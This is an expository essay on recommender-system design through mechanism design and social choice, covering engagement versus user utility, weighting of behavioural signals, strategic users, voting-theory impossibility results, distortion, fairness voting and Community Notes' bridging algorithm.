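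Credits also have practical problems. Users would have to judge videos before seeing them, and few would want to budget credits across thousands of posts. Users could also get extra credits by opening extra accounts. If credits can be sold for cash, rich users can buy them from poor users, and wealth will again influence the ranking. Credits would probably work better for occasional decisions, such as which subjects a platform should support, than for ordering every feed.

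The third option keeps real money but gives some people's dollars more weight. If the poor user's dollars count four times as much as the rich user's, her $2 offer scores 8 and his $5 offer scores 5, so the user who gains more wins. Dworczak and colleagues prove in the supplement to *Redistribution Through Markets* that a model in which people privately differ in how much they value money is equivalent to one in which the designer gives them different weights.

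But the platform can't see how much a dollar is worth to each person. If it asked, the rich user would claim to be poor so that his offer counted for more. It could estimate an average weight for each offer, since a low offer may be a sign of poverty, but it may also be a sign of indifference. Suppose half the people who offer $2 are poor, with a weight of 4, and half are rich people with little interest in the video, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 2.5, so every $2 offer scores 5 and ties with the rich user's $5 offer. To distinguish the poor user from the indifferent one, the platform needs information about their circumstances or wellbeing that their offers don't contain.

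## Clicks and ratings as reports of preference

A platform that can't use prices has to learn what users want from what they say and do. Most recommenders rely on behaviour, treating clicks, viewing time, likes and ratings as reports of how much the user values an item. But people click and reply for many reasons. Someone may open a post to find out what an alarming headline refers to, or reply because it made her angry.

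### Why users can't state all their preferences

The revelation principle lets a designer assume that people report their whole type, but it doesn't account for the effort of reporting. For a feed, a complete report would be impossibly long. A listener with 1,000 songs could hear about 10³⁰ different ten-song playlists, counting each order separately, and her value for a playlist isn't the sum of her values for the songs. Her value for a playlist also depends on what she is doing. She may want upbeat music at the gym and something quieter at work.

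Boutilier and colleagues point out that users often don't know enough about the available items to have settled preferences, and may form them while using the recommender. Even settled preferences are hard to report accurately, because people's answers depend on how the question is framed, as they did when people were asked to put a price on Facebook.

A platform can still ask users to rate an item, choose between two, or name a feature they care about, and it can let them correct a suggestion by asking for a cheaper restaurant. Answering takes effort, so the platform should ask only when the expected improvement in the recommendation outweighs that effort. Suppose a user is equally likely to want spicy or mild food, and gets 10 units of value from the right restaurant and 4 from the wrong one. Without asking, the platform provides 7 units on average. With an answer it provides 10, so the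 question is worth asking if the effort of answering takes away less than 3 units. If the platform is already 95% sure what she wants, asking adds only 0.3 units on average.

Boutilier and colleagues expect language models to make such exchanges easier, because users could describe what they want in their own words. A request for "less gloomy" news is still hard to act on, because the system has to work out what this user finds gloomy and then combine her words with what it has learned from her behaviour.

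### How more engagement can mean less utility

A host who sees a guest eat nearly a whole bowl of potato chips might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest actually hopes someone will take the bowl away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of users with inconsistent preferences. Each user has an impulsive side, which reacts to the item in front of her, and a reflective side, which thinks ahead. The model measures her utility from the reflective side's point of view.

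Three numbers describe the content. While the reflective side is interested, each item is worth *v* on average. After each item, this interest continues with probability *q*. Each item also has a probability *p* of tempting the impulsive side to go straight on to the next one, whether or not the reflective side wants to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". Each item also takes time that the user could have spent on something worth *W*.

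A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, the reflective side is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each provides a net gain of *v* − *W*. In the second, she would like to leave but keeps going for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, losing *W* on each. Adding the phases gives

utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*),

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

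If the utility would be negative, the reflective side doesn't open the app at all. The following examples set *v* = 2 and *W* = 1:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| More tempting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 0 |
| Slightly more tempting again | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

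A platform that sees visits lengthen from two items to four can't tell from this whether the user's utility has doubled or disappeared. If it keeps making the content more tempting, engagement rises steadily until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* changes, the content that maximizes engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero, which only just satisfies individual rationality. In Chen and colleagues' model of attention, a platform with full information also left users with nothing, but it converted their surplus into ad revenue. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the platform may be trying to make users happy and wrongly treating long visits as evidence that they are.

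Temptation isn't always harmful, because tempting content may also be better. Suppose *v* = 2 + 2*p* and *q* stays at 0.5. As *p* increases, utility rises from 2 to a peak of 3 at *p* = 0.5, where visits last three items. Engagement keeps rising until it peaks at about 7.4 items per visit, when utility has fallen to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to utility only until *p* reaches 0.5.

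The result depends on counting only the preferences of the user's reflective side. A user who laughs at forty videos and regrets it the next morning still got some value from them, but the formula gives no value to anything she watched after she wanted to stop. Mechanism design assumes that each participant has one utility function, so the designer has to choose which side's preferences to count for a user like this.

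### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Researchers can check engagement against reflective preferences by asking people about posts from their own feeds. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

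| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
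| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.06 would mean that people rated a tweet chosen by the ranking above one of the newest tweets about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be about 45%. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Judged by people's stated preferences, however, it was barely better than showing the newest tweets, and it was worse for political tweets.

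The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty. It contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they greatly reduced it without showing people more from their own side. That adjustment reflects a judgement about what is good for society, which did not come from the users' answers.

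The study's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and its third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had picked. A platform could search a far larger pool, which might contain civil tweets from political opponents that people would welcome. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to judge the tweets' emotions and politics, and its answers led to similar conclusions. This suggests language models can help describe content, but it doesn't show that they can predict whether a particular person wants to see it.

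### Choosing weights for different behaviours

Platforms rarely have a survey answer for each item, so they still combine predicted behaviours in a weighted sum like the one in the first section. The weights matter a great deal. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of a like. Its staff later found that the high weight on the angry reaction had led to more misinformation and toxic content. According to leaked documents, European political parties felt the ranking had forced them to be more negative.

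Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, propose three criteria for setting them:

- *Value-faithfulness* is how much more likely a user is to show the behaviour towards an item she values than towards one she values less.
- *Strategy-robustness* is how costly it is for a producer to increase the behaviour without improving the item.
- *Noise* is the variance of the platform's errors in predicting the behaviour.

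In their model, two producers compete for the top place in one user's feed, and the user benefits if the better item wins. For each behaviour, the predicted score is the item's true value, plus a bias specific to that behaviour, a random error and the effect of any manipulation. The best weight for the user is proportional to

value-faithfulness ÷ variance of the prediction error.

Dividing by variance can give the less faithful behaviour the larger weight. Suppose likes have a faithfulness of 0.3 and an error variance of 0.09, while clicks have a faithfulness of 0.1 and an error variance of 0.01. The best weights are in the ratio 3.3 to 10, so clicks should get three times the weight of likes despite being a third as faithful. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, these weights put the better item first 84% of the time, compared with 78% when weighting by faithfulness alone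 and 76% when using only one of the two behaviours. Netflix similarly came to rely more on what people watched than on their ratings, which were scarcer.

In this model, manipulation doesn't change which weights are best for the user. Both producers find manipulation equally hard and get the same reward for winning, so they manipulate equally and their efforts cancel out. The effort still lowers their welfare, so they are better off when the platform favours behaviours that are hard to manipulate. They have little reason to manipulate when noise makes the ranking almost random, or when there is so little noise that a little manipulation won't change the winner.

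The conclusion about users would not hold if manipulation were easier for the producer of the worse item, or if it changed the item itself. A misleading headline wastes the reader's time even if a rival's headline is equally misleading. YouTube gave more weight to likes and dislikes, and less to views, partly to discourage misleading titles.

Milli and colleagues tested the formula on data on roughly 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They assumed that a "love" reaction showed that a user valued a link, and measured the faithfulness of each of the five other reactions by its correlation with "love". They then used each month's data from 2017 to choose weights for ranking the next month's most viewed links. Their weights produced more value by this measure than Facebook's actual weights or weights based on faithfulness alone. The top links also contained less misinformation and came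 from more reliable websites, although the formula used neither as a goal.

The improvement in reliability is the more informative result because it doesn't depend on the assumption about "love". But nobody saw the new rankings, so the test can't show how readers or publishers would have responded. It also used the same predictions for every user, whereas a real feed would personalize them.

### Inferring value from "See less often"

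The correlation with "love" is a rough way to measure faithfulness. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) presents a more careful method and applies it to notifications sent to millions of Twitter users. The researchers treat value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and tie it to one behaviour, the *anchor*, whose meaning they think they know. Their anchor is pressing the "See less often" button, and they assume that nobody presses it on a tweet they value.

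A hypothetical example shows how the anchor helps interpret other behaviours. Suppose that 4% of people who click a notification without valuing it press "See less often". If only 1% of people who click and then watch a video press it, a quarter of them did not value the notification and three quarters did. This assumes that people who did not value the notification press the button at the same rate whether or not they watched the video. To estimate rates like the 4%, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones that an algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithm's.

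Starting from a 50% chance that a user values a tweet, they estimated the chance after seeing each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Full model | Model that ignores the link between clicking and the button |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 65% | 32% |
| Watched the video | 77% | 25% |
| Replied | 93% | 57% |
| Spent more than 12 seconds on the tweet | 95% | 25% |

The last column comes from a version that left out the fact that people are more likely to press the button after opening a tweet, since they need to see it before they can judge it. Without that link, the calculation counts watching a video as a sign of dislike. So instead of choosing weights, a person using the method has to choose an anchor and a map of how behaviours affect one another. The researchers preferred the full model because its results looked sensible, but they didn't compare those results with users' own statements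 about which tweets they valued.

The assumption about the anchor may also be wrong. The guest at the party enjoys the chips but would still press "See less often" if the bowl had such a button, to tell the host what she wants in future rather than whether she enjoyed the last handful.

### Users who manage their own feeds

People who know that a platform learns from their behaviour may change how they behave to influence what they see next. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with a music player they built. The 657 people in the final sample each listened to two five-minute sessions of randomly chosen songs. The researchers told half that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, they told some people that the system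 would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information.

People who thought likes and dislikes mattered used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. Those expecting personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They seemed to give up some listening pleasure to teach the system faster. The expected effect on listening time was weaker and wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

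Participants may have been trying to please the researchers, but that wouldn't easily explain why people told that listening time mattered gave three fewer likes and dislikes than people told nothing. Their instructions didn't mention likes or dislikes. In a survey afterwards, about 47% described trying to influence recommendations in their own lives. Some used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods, and some ignored things they liked to avoid seeing too many of them. The survey asked directly whether people "hide" things from their algorithm, which may have encouraged them to think of examples, and ChatGPT classified the answers.

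The experiment measured how often people gave feedback, not whether the feedback was true. Someone who presses the like button more often because it counts may simply be giving the platform better information. The evidence for misreporting therefore comes mainly from what people said about themselves.

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) found even more of this behaviour in an online survey about TikTok, where nearly 60% of respondents said they deliberately curated their feeds. In the paper's model, this curation harms users even though they and the platform want exactly the same thing. A new user first sees a range of items while the platform learns her tastes, and then receives whatever it thinks she likes best.

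Suppose most users like football and comedy, while a minority likes chess and comedy. The platform first shows a chess fan ten comedy clips, each worth 1 to her. If she watches them, there is a 50% chance that the platform will mistake her for a football fan and send her forty football clips, worth nothing to her, instead of forty chess clips worth 1 each. If she skips them, it will identify her correctly. Watching the comedy clips would gain her 10 but lose her 20 on average, so she skips clips she would have enjoyed. She may also watch bad chess clips to make her tastes clearer.

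The platform then learns that chess fans dislike comedy and love every chess clip. A chess fan who behaves naturally no longer fits the pattern, so the others' behaviour makes it harder for the platform to recognise her. Haupt and colleagues suggest that the platform promise to ignore views of content that everybody likes, give small groups more weight when it is unsure, and begin with items that are enjoyable and informative. Separate controls could also help, such as a button for future recommendations that lets the chess fan watch the comedy and still ask for chess.

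Boutilier and colleagues expect little strategic behaviour from users, and think that much of it will consist of promoting favourite artists or creators. They disagree with Cen and colleagues partly about what counts as strategic. If a listener picks a song to get more like it, and believes that the platform is trying to help her, Cen and colleagues call this strategic and Boutilier and colleagues don't. The evidence supports Boutilier and colleagues' narrower claim that few users reason about what other users and creators will do, since neither survey suggests that many people do this, but it doesn't support treating clicks as simple choices of the best available item.

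*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) argues that behaviour recorded under one algorithm may not predict behaviour under another. For example, if a platform finds that likes accurately reflect what users prefer and triples their weight, users who notice may start to use likes differently, in which case the platform's earlier estimate of their accuracy no longer applies.

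Honest ratings can also produce bad recommendations. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies a system that summarises everyone's ratings with a few broad patterns and does little exploration. If 90 people like only football and 10 like only chess, the system may keep the football pattern and discard the weaker chess pattern. The chess fans then get football, although everyone rated honestly. If some football fans also rate chess highly, the chess pattern can become strong enough to keep. Under suitable conditions, this improves the minority's recommendations without making the majority's worse. Incentive compatibility would not have solved this problem, because the fault lies in how the system uses the ratings.

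### When the feed changes what people want

Standard mechanism design assumes each participant's type is fixed before the mechanism begins, but a recommender may change it. Agarwal and Brown's *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* models a person whose choices from each menu depend partly on what she has already consumed on the platform. The platform's objective is to earn a reward, such as ad revenue, while keeping her consumption varied.

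This makes it hard to say which policy serves a user best. Suppose a year of documentaries would leave her valuing documentaries at 8 and prank videos at 3, and a year of prank videos would leave her valuing pranks at 8 and documentaries at 3. Whichever feed the platform chooses, she will later truthfully report that it was the right one. A survey at the end of the year is therefore no better than her clicks for deciding which feed to show her. The platform could use her preferences from the start of the year, but she may not have had any yet, and people sometimes have good reasons to be glad that their tastes changed.

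Boutilier and colleagues note that a user's behaviour may change because she has learned that she likes something, rather than because her preferences have changed. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommendation may have had the same taste all along. Both explanations can produce identical clicks, but a designer would welcome the discovery and might worry about a taste that the platform had created. Requiring some variety reduces the risk in either case, but someone still has to decide how much is enough.

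### What engagement misses about creators

Engagement is an even poorer measure of utility for creators than for users. Users at least experience the items they click on, while a creator may care about income, reputation, influence or who is in the audience. Boutilier and colleagues expect the value of extra views to vary with how many a creator already has, and perhaps with when the views arrive. A teacher who makes videos for her students may prefer 1,000 views from them to 10,000 from strangers. A musician who needs a steady income may prefer 5,000 plays a week for ten weeks to 50,000 in one week and none after that. A system that counts total engagement would rank the teacher's options in the wrong order and treat the musician's as equal.

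Measuring creators' welfare by engagement also leaves out what they spend to get it. *Choosing the Right Weights* models two creators competing for the top place. The winner gets 1 and the other gets nothing, so their average payoff before costs is 0.5. If each spends the equivalent of 0.1 on manipulation, the average falls to 0.4. A platform that measured creators' welfare by their share of the audience would miss this loss, because one of them still wins the top place.

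The platform could try to infer creators' preferences from what they do, but it would need to know what they can make and what they believe. A creator who stops posting about fermentation may have grown tired of it, found it too expensive to film, or wrongly decided that nobody was interested. Better information would lead her to resume only in the last case. The platform could ask her why she stopped, but like creator 2, she may exaggerate if that brings her more viewers.

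## Voting rules and impossibility theorems in ranking

Prices, clicks and ratings are used to estimate how much a person values an item. A platform could collect less information by recording only how each user ranks the items. It could then combine users' rankings without deciding whether one person's 8 out of 10 means the same as another's. According to *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011), the economist Kenneth Arrow worked with rankings because he thought them a more suitable basis for collective decisions than utilities, which are very difficult to compare between people.

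Suppose three users share one list, such as a trending page that looks the same to everyone, and rank three posts as follows:

| | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | A | B | C |
| User 2 | B | C | A |
| User 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose that among three users, two prefer post A to post B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever post the page shows first, a majority would rather see a different one first. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

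### Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In 1950 Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't limited to majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn every possible combination of users' rankings into one shared ranking without cycles. It applies when there are at least three items and a finite number of users. In its later form, it considers two conditions:

- *Pareto*: if every user ranks A above B, the shared ranking does too.
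- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the order of A and B in the shared ranking depends only on how each user orders A and B, and not on where anyone puts C.

The only rules that satisfy both conditions are dictatorships, which copy one particular user's ranking whatever the others want (*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, 2021).

Independence matters when producers control the items. With three posts, the *Borda count*, a common voting rule, gives a post two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last. Suppose three users prefer A to B, two prefer B to A, and all five put C last. A gets 8 points and B gets 7. The producer of B, who also owns C, then edits C into a slightly worse copy of B, so that everyone now ranks it just below B. B still has 7 points, but A drops to 6 because the two users who prefer B now put A last. B now ranks first, although no user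 has changed their preference between A and B.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related theorem about honesty in the 1970s, for rules that pick a single winner from at least three items without using chance. If users may hold any ranking, every item can win under some set of reports, and no user can ever gain by misreporting, then the rule is a dictatorship. In the example, suppose ties go to A. After the edit, one of A's three fans can claim to like B least, which cuts B's score to 6, and A wins the tie. Auctions and the Clarke–Groves mechanism avoid the theorem by using payments. They assume that everyone would rather pay less, so they don't have to allow for every possible ranking of outcomes.

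### Predicting one user's preferences from other people's

Many recommenders use *collaborative filtering*, which predicts what a user will like from other people's ratings or behaviour. In *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems*, Pennock, Horvitz and Giles (2000) pointed out that this is also a way of combining preferences. They found that researchers who design such systems often make assumptions similar to Arrow's. They also extended results from social choice theory to collaborative filtering and found that only very restrictive methods had all the properties they wanted.

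One restrictive way to meet Arrow's two conditions is to permanently assign each user another user as a guide and copy the guide's ranking. If all the other users prefer A to B, so does the guide, and the guide's opinion of C never affects the order of A and B. But this method ignores everyone else's ratings, and the guide's tastes may be quite different from the user's.

Real systems match users with similar tastes, which violates independence. Suppose Ana prefers jazz to folk and Ben prefers folk to jazz. If a new user's ratings of rock albums match Ana's, the system recommends jazz to him, and if they match Ben's, it recommends folk. His ratings of rock therefore determine how the system ranks jazz and folk. These ratings are useful evidence about his taste, although this kind of influence would be strange in an election. Independence is therefore the most natural condition for a designer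 to drop. Dropping it lets someone manipulate a group's recommendations by creating fake accounts that copy the group's ratings of popular albums and then praise an album the group has never heard of.

A designer could instead keep independence by averaging everyone's ratings of each item. The order of A and B then depends only on their ratings, but the numbers must mean the same thing for every user. Someone who uses the whole scale from 1 to 10 would have more influence than someone who rates everything between 6 and 8.

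Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2020), in *Tailored Recommendations*, propose two conditions made for personal recommendations. The system must respect any preference that the user has already stated, and it must follow any preference that all the other users share. They show that a typical collaborative filter can fail the second condition:

| Item | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
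| The user's own ratings | 3 | 4 | 6 | none | none |
| Person 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Collaborative filter's predictions | | | | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Average of persons 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4.5 |

The user's ratings are correlated with person 1's but not with person 2's, so the filter ignores person 2 and recommends *e* above *c*, although both people prefer *c*. Danan and colleagues prove that a system meets both conditions only if it relies on "virtual guides". A virtual guide is a weighted combination of other people's ratings, with no negative weights, that reproduces the user's own ratings. In this example, the only virtual guide is the simple average, which puts *d* first and *c* above *e*.

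This method doesn't require a common unit. If person 1 doubled all her ratings, the guide would halve her weight and the recommendations would stay the same. The system uses other people's ratings only as evidence about this user's taste, so it never has to weigh one person's satisfaction against another's. But the method assumes all ratings are honest, and it may settle few rankings when ratings are sparse. When Danan and colleagues left out three of the thirteen ratings, many different guides fitted the data. All of them ranked *d* above *b* and both *b* and *c* above *a*, but they had no other rankings in common. On a platform with millions of users, there may also be hardly any pair of items that everyone else ranks the same way.

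### Where the theorems don't apply

Arrow's theorem is about a single ranking that everyone shares. A personalised feed doesn't need one, because each user can be the dictator of her own list. In the three-user cycle, each user sees her favourite post first. The platform still needs a collective decision when one user's list affects another's, as with the creator who needed four viewers to stay. It also needs one when it has to treat everyone alike, for example when it chooses a default order for new users or decides whether to put a warning on a post.

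The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also assumes that people may rank the outcomes in any order. If each user cares only about her own feed, many of those rankings can't occur, so the theorem doesn't apply. Even then, there may be no useful rule that keeps reports honest. For example, Creator 2 cared only about her own audience, but no rule without payments could both respond to her report and keep it honest.

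Some restrictions on preferences solve the problem. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), a paper about combining the results of several benchmarks, cites one from a 1966 theorem by Amartya Sen. With an odd number of users, majority voting produces a consistent ranking if, for any three items, the users all agree that a particular one is not the best, all agree that it is not the worst, or all agree that it is not in the middle. The cycle of three users violates this condition because each post comes first for one user, second for another and last for the third.

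In the best-known case where a voting rule gives nobody a reason to lie, the options lie along a line and each person prefers options closer to their favourite. Suppose five users share a group feed and want 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80% of it to be news. If the platform chooses the median, 30%, nobody gains by lying. If the user who wants 60% claims to want 100%, the median stays at 30%. If she claims to want less than 30%, the median moves further from her favourite. If the platform used the average instead, she could raise it from 40% to 48% by claiming to want 100%. The median works for a single quantity, but posts usually differ in many ways.

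A platform can also avoid the impossibility results by choosing at random. If it picks a random user and shows everyone that user's favourite post, nobody has a reason to lie, because a user's report matters only if that user is picked, and then it alone decides the outcome. To avoid leaving a single decision to luck, the platform could use the probabilities as shares of exposure, so that a post that is the favourite of 30% of users gets 30% of the views.

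### The welfare lost by ignoring intensity

Rankings show that a user prefers A to B but not by how much. Suppose 51 users barely prefer A and get about 0.5 units of utility from either item. The other 49 get 1 unit from B and nothing from A. A majority vote picks A, which produces 51 × 0.5 = 25.5 units. B would produce 25.5 + 49 = 74.5, almost three times as much. Choosing a random user's favourite gives B a 49% chance and produces 49.5 units on average.

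Researchers use *distortion* to measure how much total utility a voting rule can lose by relying only on rankings. It is the highest possible ratio of the best item's total utility to that of the item the rule picks, over all utilities consistent with the rankings. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), a survey, traces the concept to a 2006 paper by Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein.

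*Optimal Social Choice Functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2012) works out how large the loss can be when there are *m* items. It assumes that each user's utilities add up to 1, so that everyone has equal weight. Without this assumption, one user with an enormous utility for a single item could make the loss from almost any choice very large. But the assumption is itself an interpersonal comparison, so measuring the loss from a vote requires comparing one user's gain with another's loss, even though voting on rankings does not.

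Voting rules that don't use chance can pick an item with far less total utility than the best one. Suppose 100 users choose among ten items and the item with the most first places wins. Item A comes first for 11 users, who value all ten items at 0.1 each, and is worth nothing to everybody else. Item B comes first for nine users, who value it at 1. The other eight items come first for ten users each, and all 80 of those users put B second and value it at 0.5. A wins with a total utility of 1.1, while B would have produced 1.1 + 9 + 40 = 50.1. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) reports that even the best rule without chance has a distortion that grows in proportion to the square of the number of items.

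If the rule can choose at random, the worst loss grows only in proportion to √*m*, where *m* is the number of items. To see why it can't grow more slowly, suppose there are 100 items and ten groups of ten users, each group with a different favourite. Any rule must give at least one of these favourites a chance of 10% or less. Suppose each user in that group values the favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 90 users value every item at 0.01. That favourite is then worth 10 + 0.9 = 10.9 in total, and every other item is worth 0.9. The rule produces at most 0.1 × 10.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.9 on average, less than a fifth of the value of always choosing that favourite.

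Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues also found a simple rule that comes close to this limit. Half the time it picks an item uniformly at random. Otherwise it picks an item with probability proportional to its score, which is 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second, 1/3 for each third and so on. An item that a user ranks third can be worth at most 1/3 to her, because the two items above it are worth at least as much and the total is 1. An item that is worth a lot overall must therefore have a high score, which gives it a good chance of being picked. The distortion of this rule is at most on the order of √(*m* log *m*), and a more complicated rule in the same paper nearly removed the logarithm. Ebadian and colleagues removed it completely by borrowing a method for choosing representative committees, since the worst losses come from neglecting the favourite of a large group. They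 also report that the simpler rule gives users no reason to lie, and that no rule with this property can have distortion of a lower order. Requiring this property therefore adds little, in the worst case, to the distortion that using rankings already causes.

These losses are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. If each user's utility for each item is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the Borda count gives the highest expected welfare of any rule that uses only rankings. This is because the average gap in utility between neighbouring places is then constant throughout the list, as is the gap in Borda points. With data on real utilities, a platform could estimate better points for each place. In tests on simulated and real data, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues found that several such scoring rules, including Borda, lost very little welfare.

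The loss is also limited if users prefer items that are closer to them in some shared space, which is the assumption behind representing users and items as embeddings. Suppose two items, A and B, are 2 units apart. Half the users are at B, and the other half are midway between the items and slightly prefer A. The vote is tied, so a rule may pick A, whose average distance from users is 1.5, compared with 0.5 for B. That is three times the best possible distance, and some rules that don't use chance never do worse than this, however many items there are. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule that uses chance and guarantees a ratio of at most 2.1248. No rule can guarantee less than 2.11264. The best guarantee published in 2024 was about 2.75. The main ideas in the new analysis came from two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and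 GPT-6 Astra. The guarantee still depends on a common unit, because it treats a unit of distance as equally bad for everyone.

A platform can also recover some information about intensity, because people who barely prefer A won't always choose it. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) redefines distortion for voters whose rankings are random, with probabilities that depend on their utilities. If the 51 nearly indifferent users in the example chose A only half the time, B would win by about 74 votes to 26. The platform can also ask users how much they value particular items. Ebadian and colleagues cite a proof that asking each person a number of questions that grows only with the square of log *m* is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor.

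### Voting among fairness goals

A recommender can treat fairness goals, not just users, as voters. *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (Aird, Štefancová et al., 2024) uses voting rules to combine several definitions of fairness to producers. In its system, SCRUF-D, each fairness goal has a software agent that tracks how well recent recommendations have met it. When a user arrives, an allocation rule chooses which agents will influence the list. A voting rule then combines the chosen agents' rankings with the ordinary recommender's.

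The first test of the system used records of microloans, with three agents that promoted loans above $5,000, loans to countries that attract little funding, and loans in neglected sectors such as particular kinds of business. Each agent measured fairness differently. The agent for neglected sectors, for example, had a target of 20% of recommendations. A second test used film ratings, with agents for films by women, films not in English and older films.

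One allocation rule always picks the agent whose goal the system is furthest from meeting. Another picks an agent by lottery, where each agent's weight is how unfair recent results have been to it, multiplied by the square of how well its goal matches the user. Suppose one agent has an unfairness of 0.4 and a match of 0.5, and a second has an unfairness of 0.2 and a match of 1. Their weights are 0.1 and 0.2, so the second agent is twice as likely to be chosen. In the tests, always picking the worst-off agent produced very fair results but made the recommendations noticeably less accurate, because the rule ignored what users wanted.

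The most successful method for combining rankings also used the recommender's scores. It adds a bonus to the score of each item that an agent wants to promote. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 and the best unpromoted loan scores 0.9. A promoted loan that scores 0.7 rises above it, but one that scores 0.2 does not. The Borda count, which uses only ranks, can't distinguish these cases if the promoted loan ranks second in both. On the microloan data, the bonus method scored above 0.9 out of 1 for fairness with no noticeable loss of accuracy, while Borda improved fairness least.

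These results come from stored data, so they don't show how lenders or borrowers would respond. Aird and colleagues also chose the fairness goals themselves and had not yet consulted the people affected. If real organisations set the goals, they would have a reason to exaggerate. An organisation that receives 20% of recommendations fully meets a 20% target, but if it raises its target to 40%, it appears to be only halfway there and gets more help.

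### Ranking by agreement between opposing groups

A majority vote can also fail because one side has more voters. *Bridging* methods instead favour items approved by people who usually disagree. The largest system of this kind is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. If a note scores high enough, everyone who sees the post also sees the note.

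At first the system, then named Birdwatch, showed a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. Its replacement, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe in *Birdwatch*, predicts each rating as

μ + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub> · *f*<sub>n</sub>.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*<sub>u</sub> is how generous the rater is, and *i*<sub>n</sub> is how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The numbers *f*<sub>u</sub> and *f*<sub>n</sub> place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The system estimates these positions from the ratings alone, placing people who judge notes alike close together. It then shows the notes for which *i*<sub>n</sub> is at least 0.40.

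The following invented example compares the two rules, with μ at 0.3, raters of average generosity, and the two sides at +1 and −1 on the scale:

| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from one side | 90 of 90 | 40 of 50 |
| Helpful ratings from the other side | 0 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| Share of all ratings | 90% | 80% |
| Average of the two sides | 50% | 80% |
| *i*<sub>n</sub> | 0.2 | 0.5 |
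| Old rule | Shown | Not shown |
| Bridging rule | Not shown | Shown |

The real model is stricter than this, because it penalises large values of *i*<sub>n</sub> five times as heavily as large values on the viewpoint scale. It therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible and counts only the remaining approval as a sign of general helpfulness. Like collaborative filtering, it violates independence, because a note's score depends on how its raters judged other notes.

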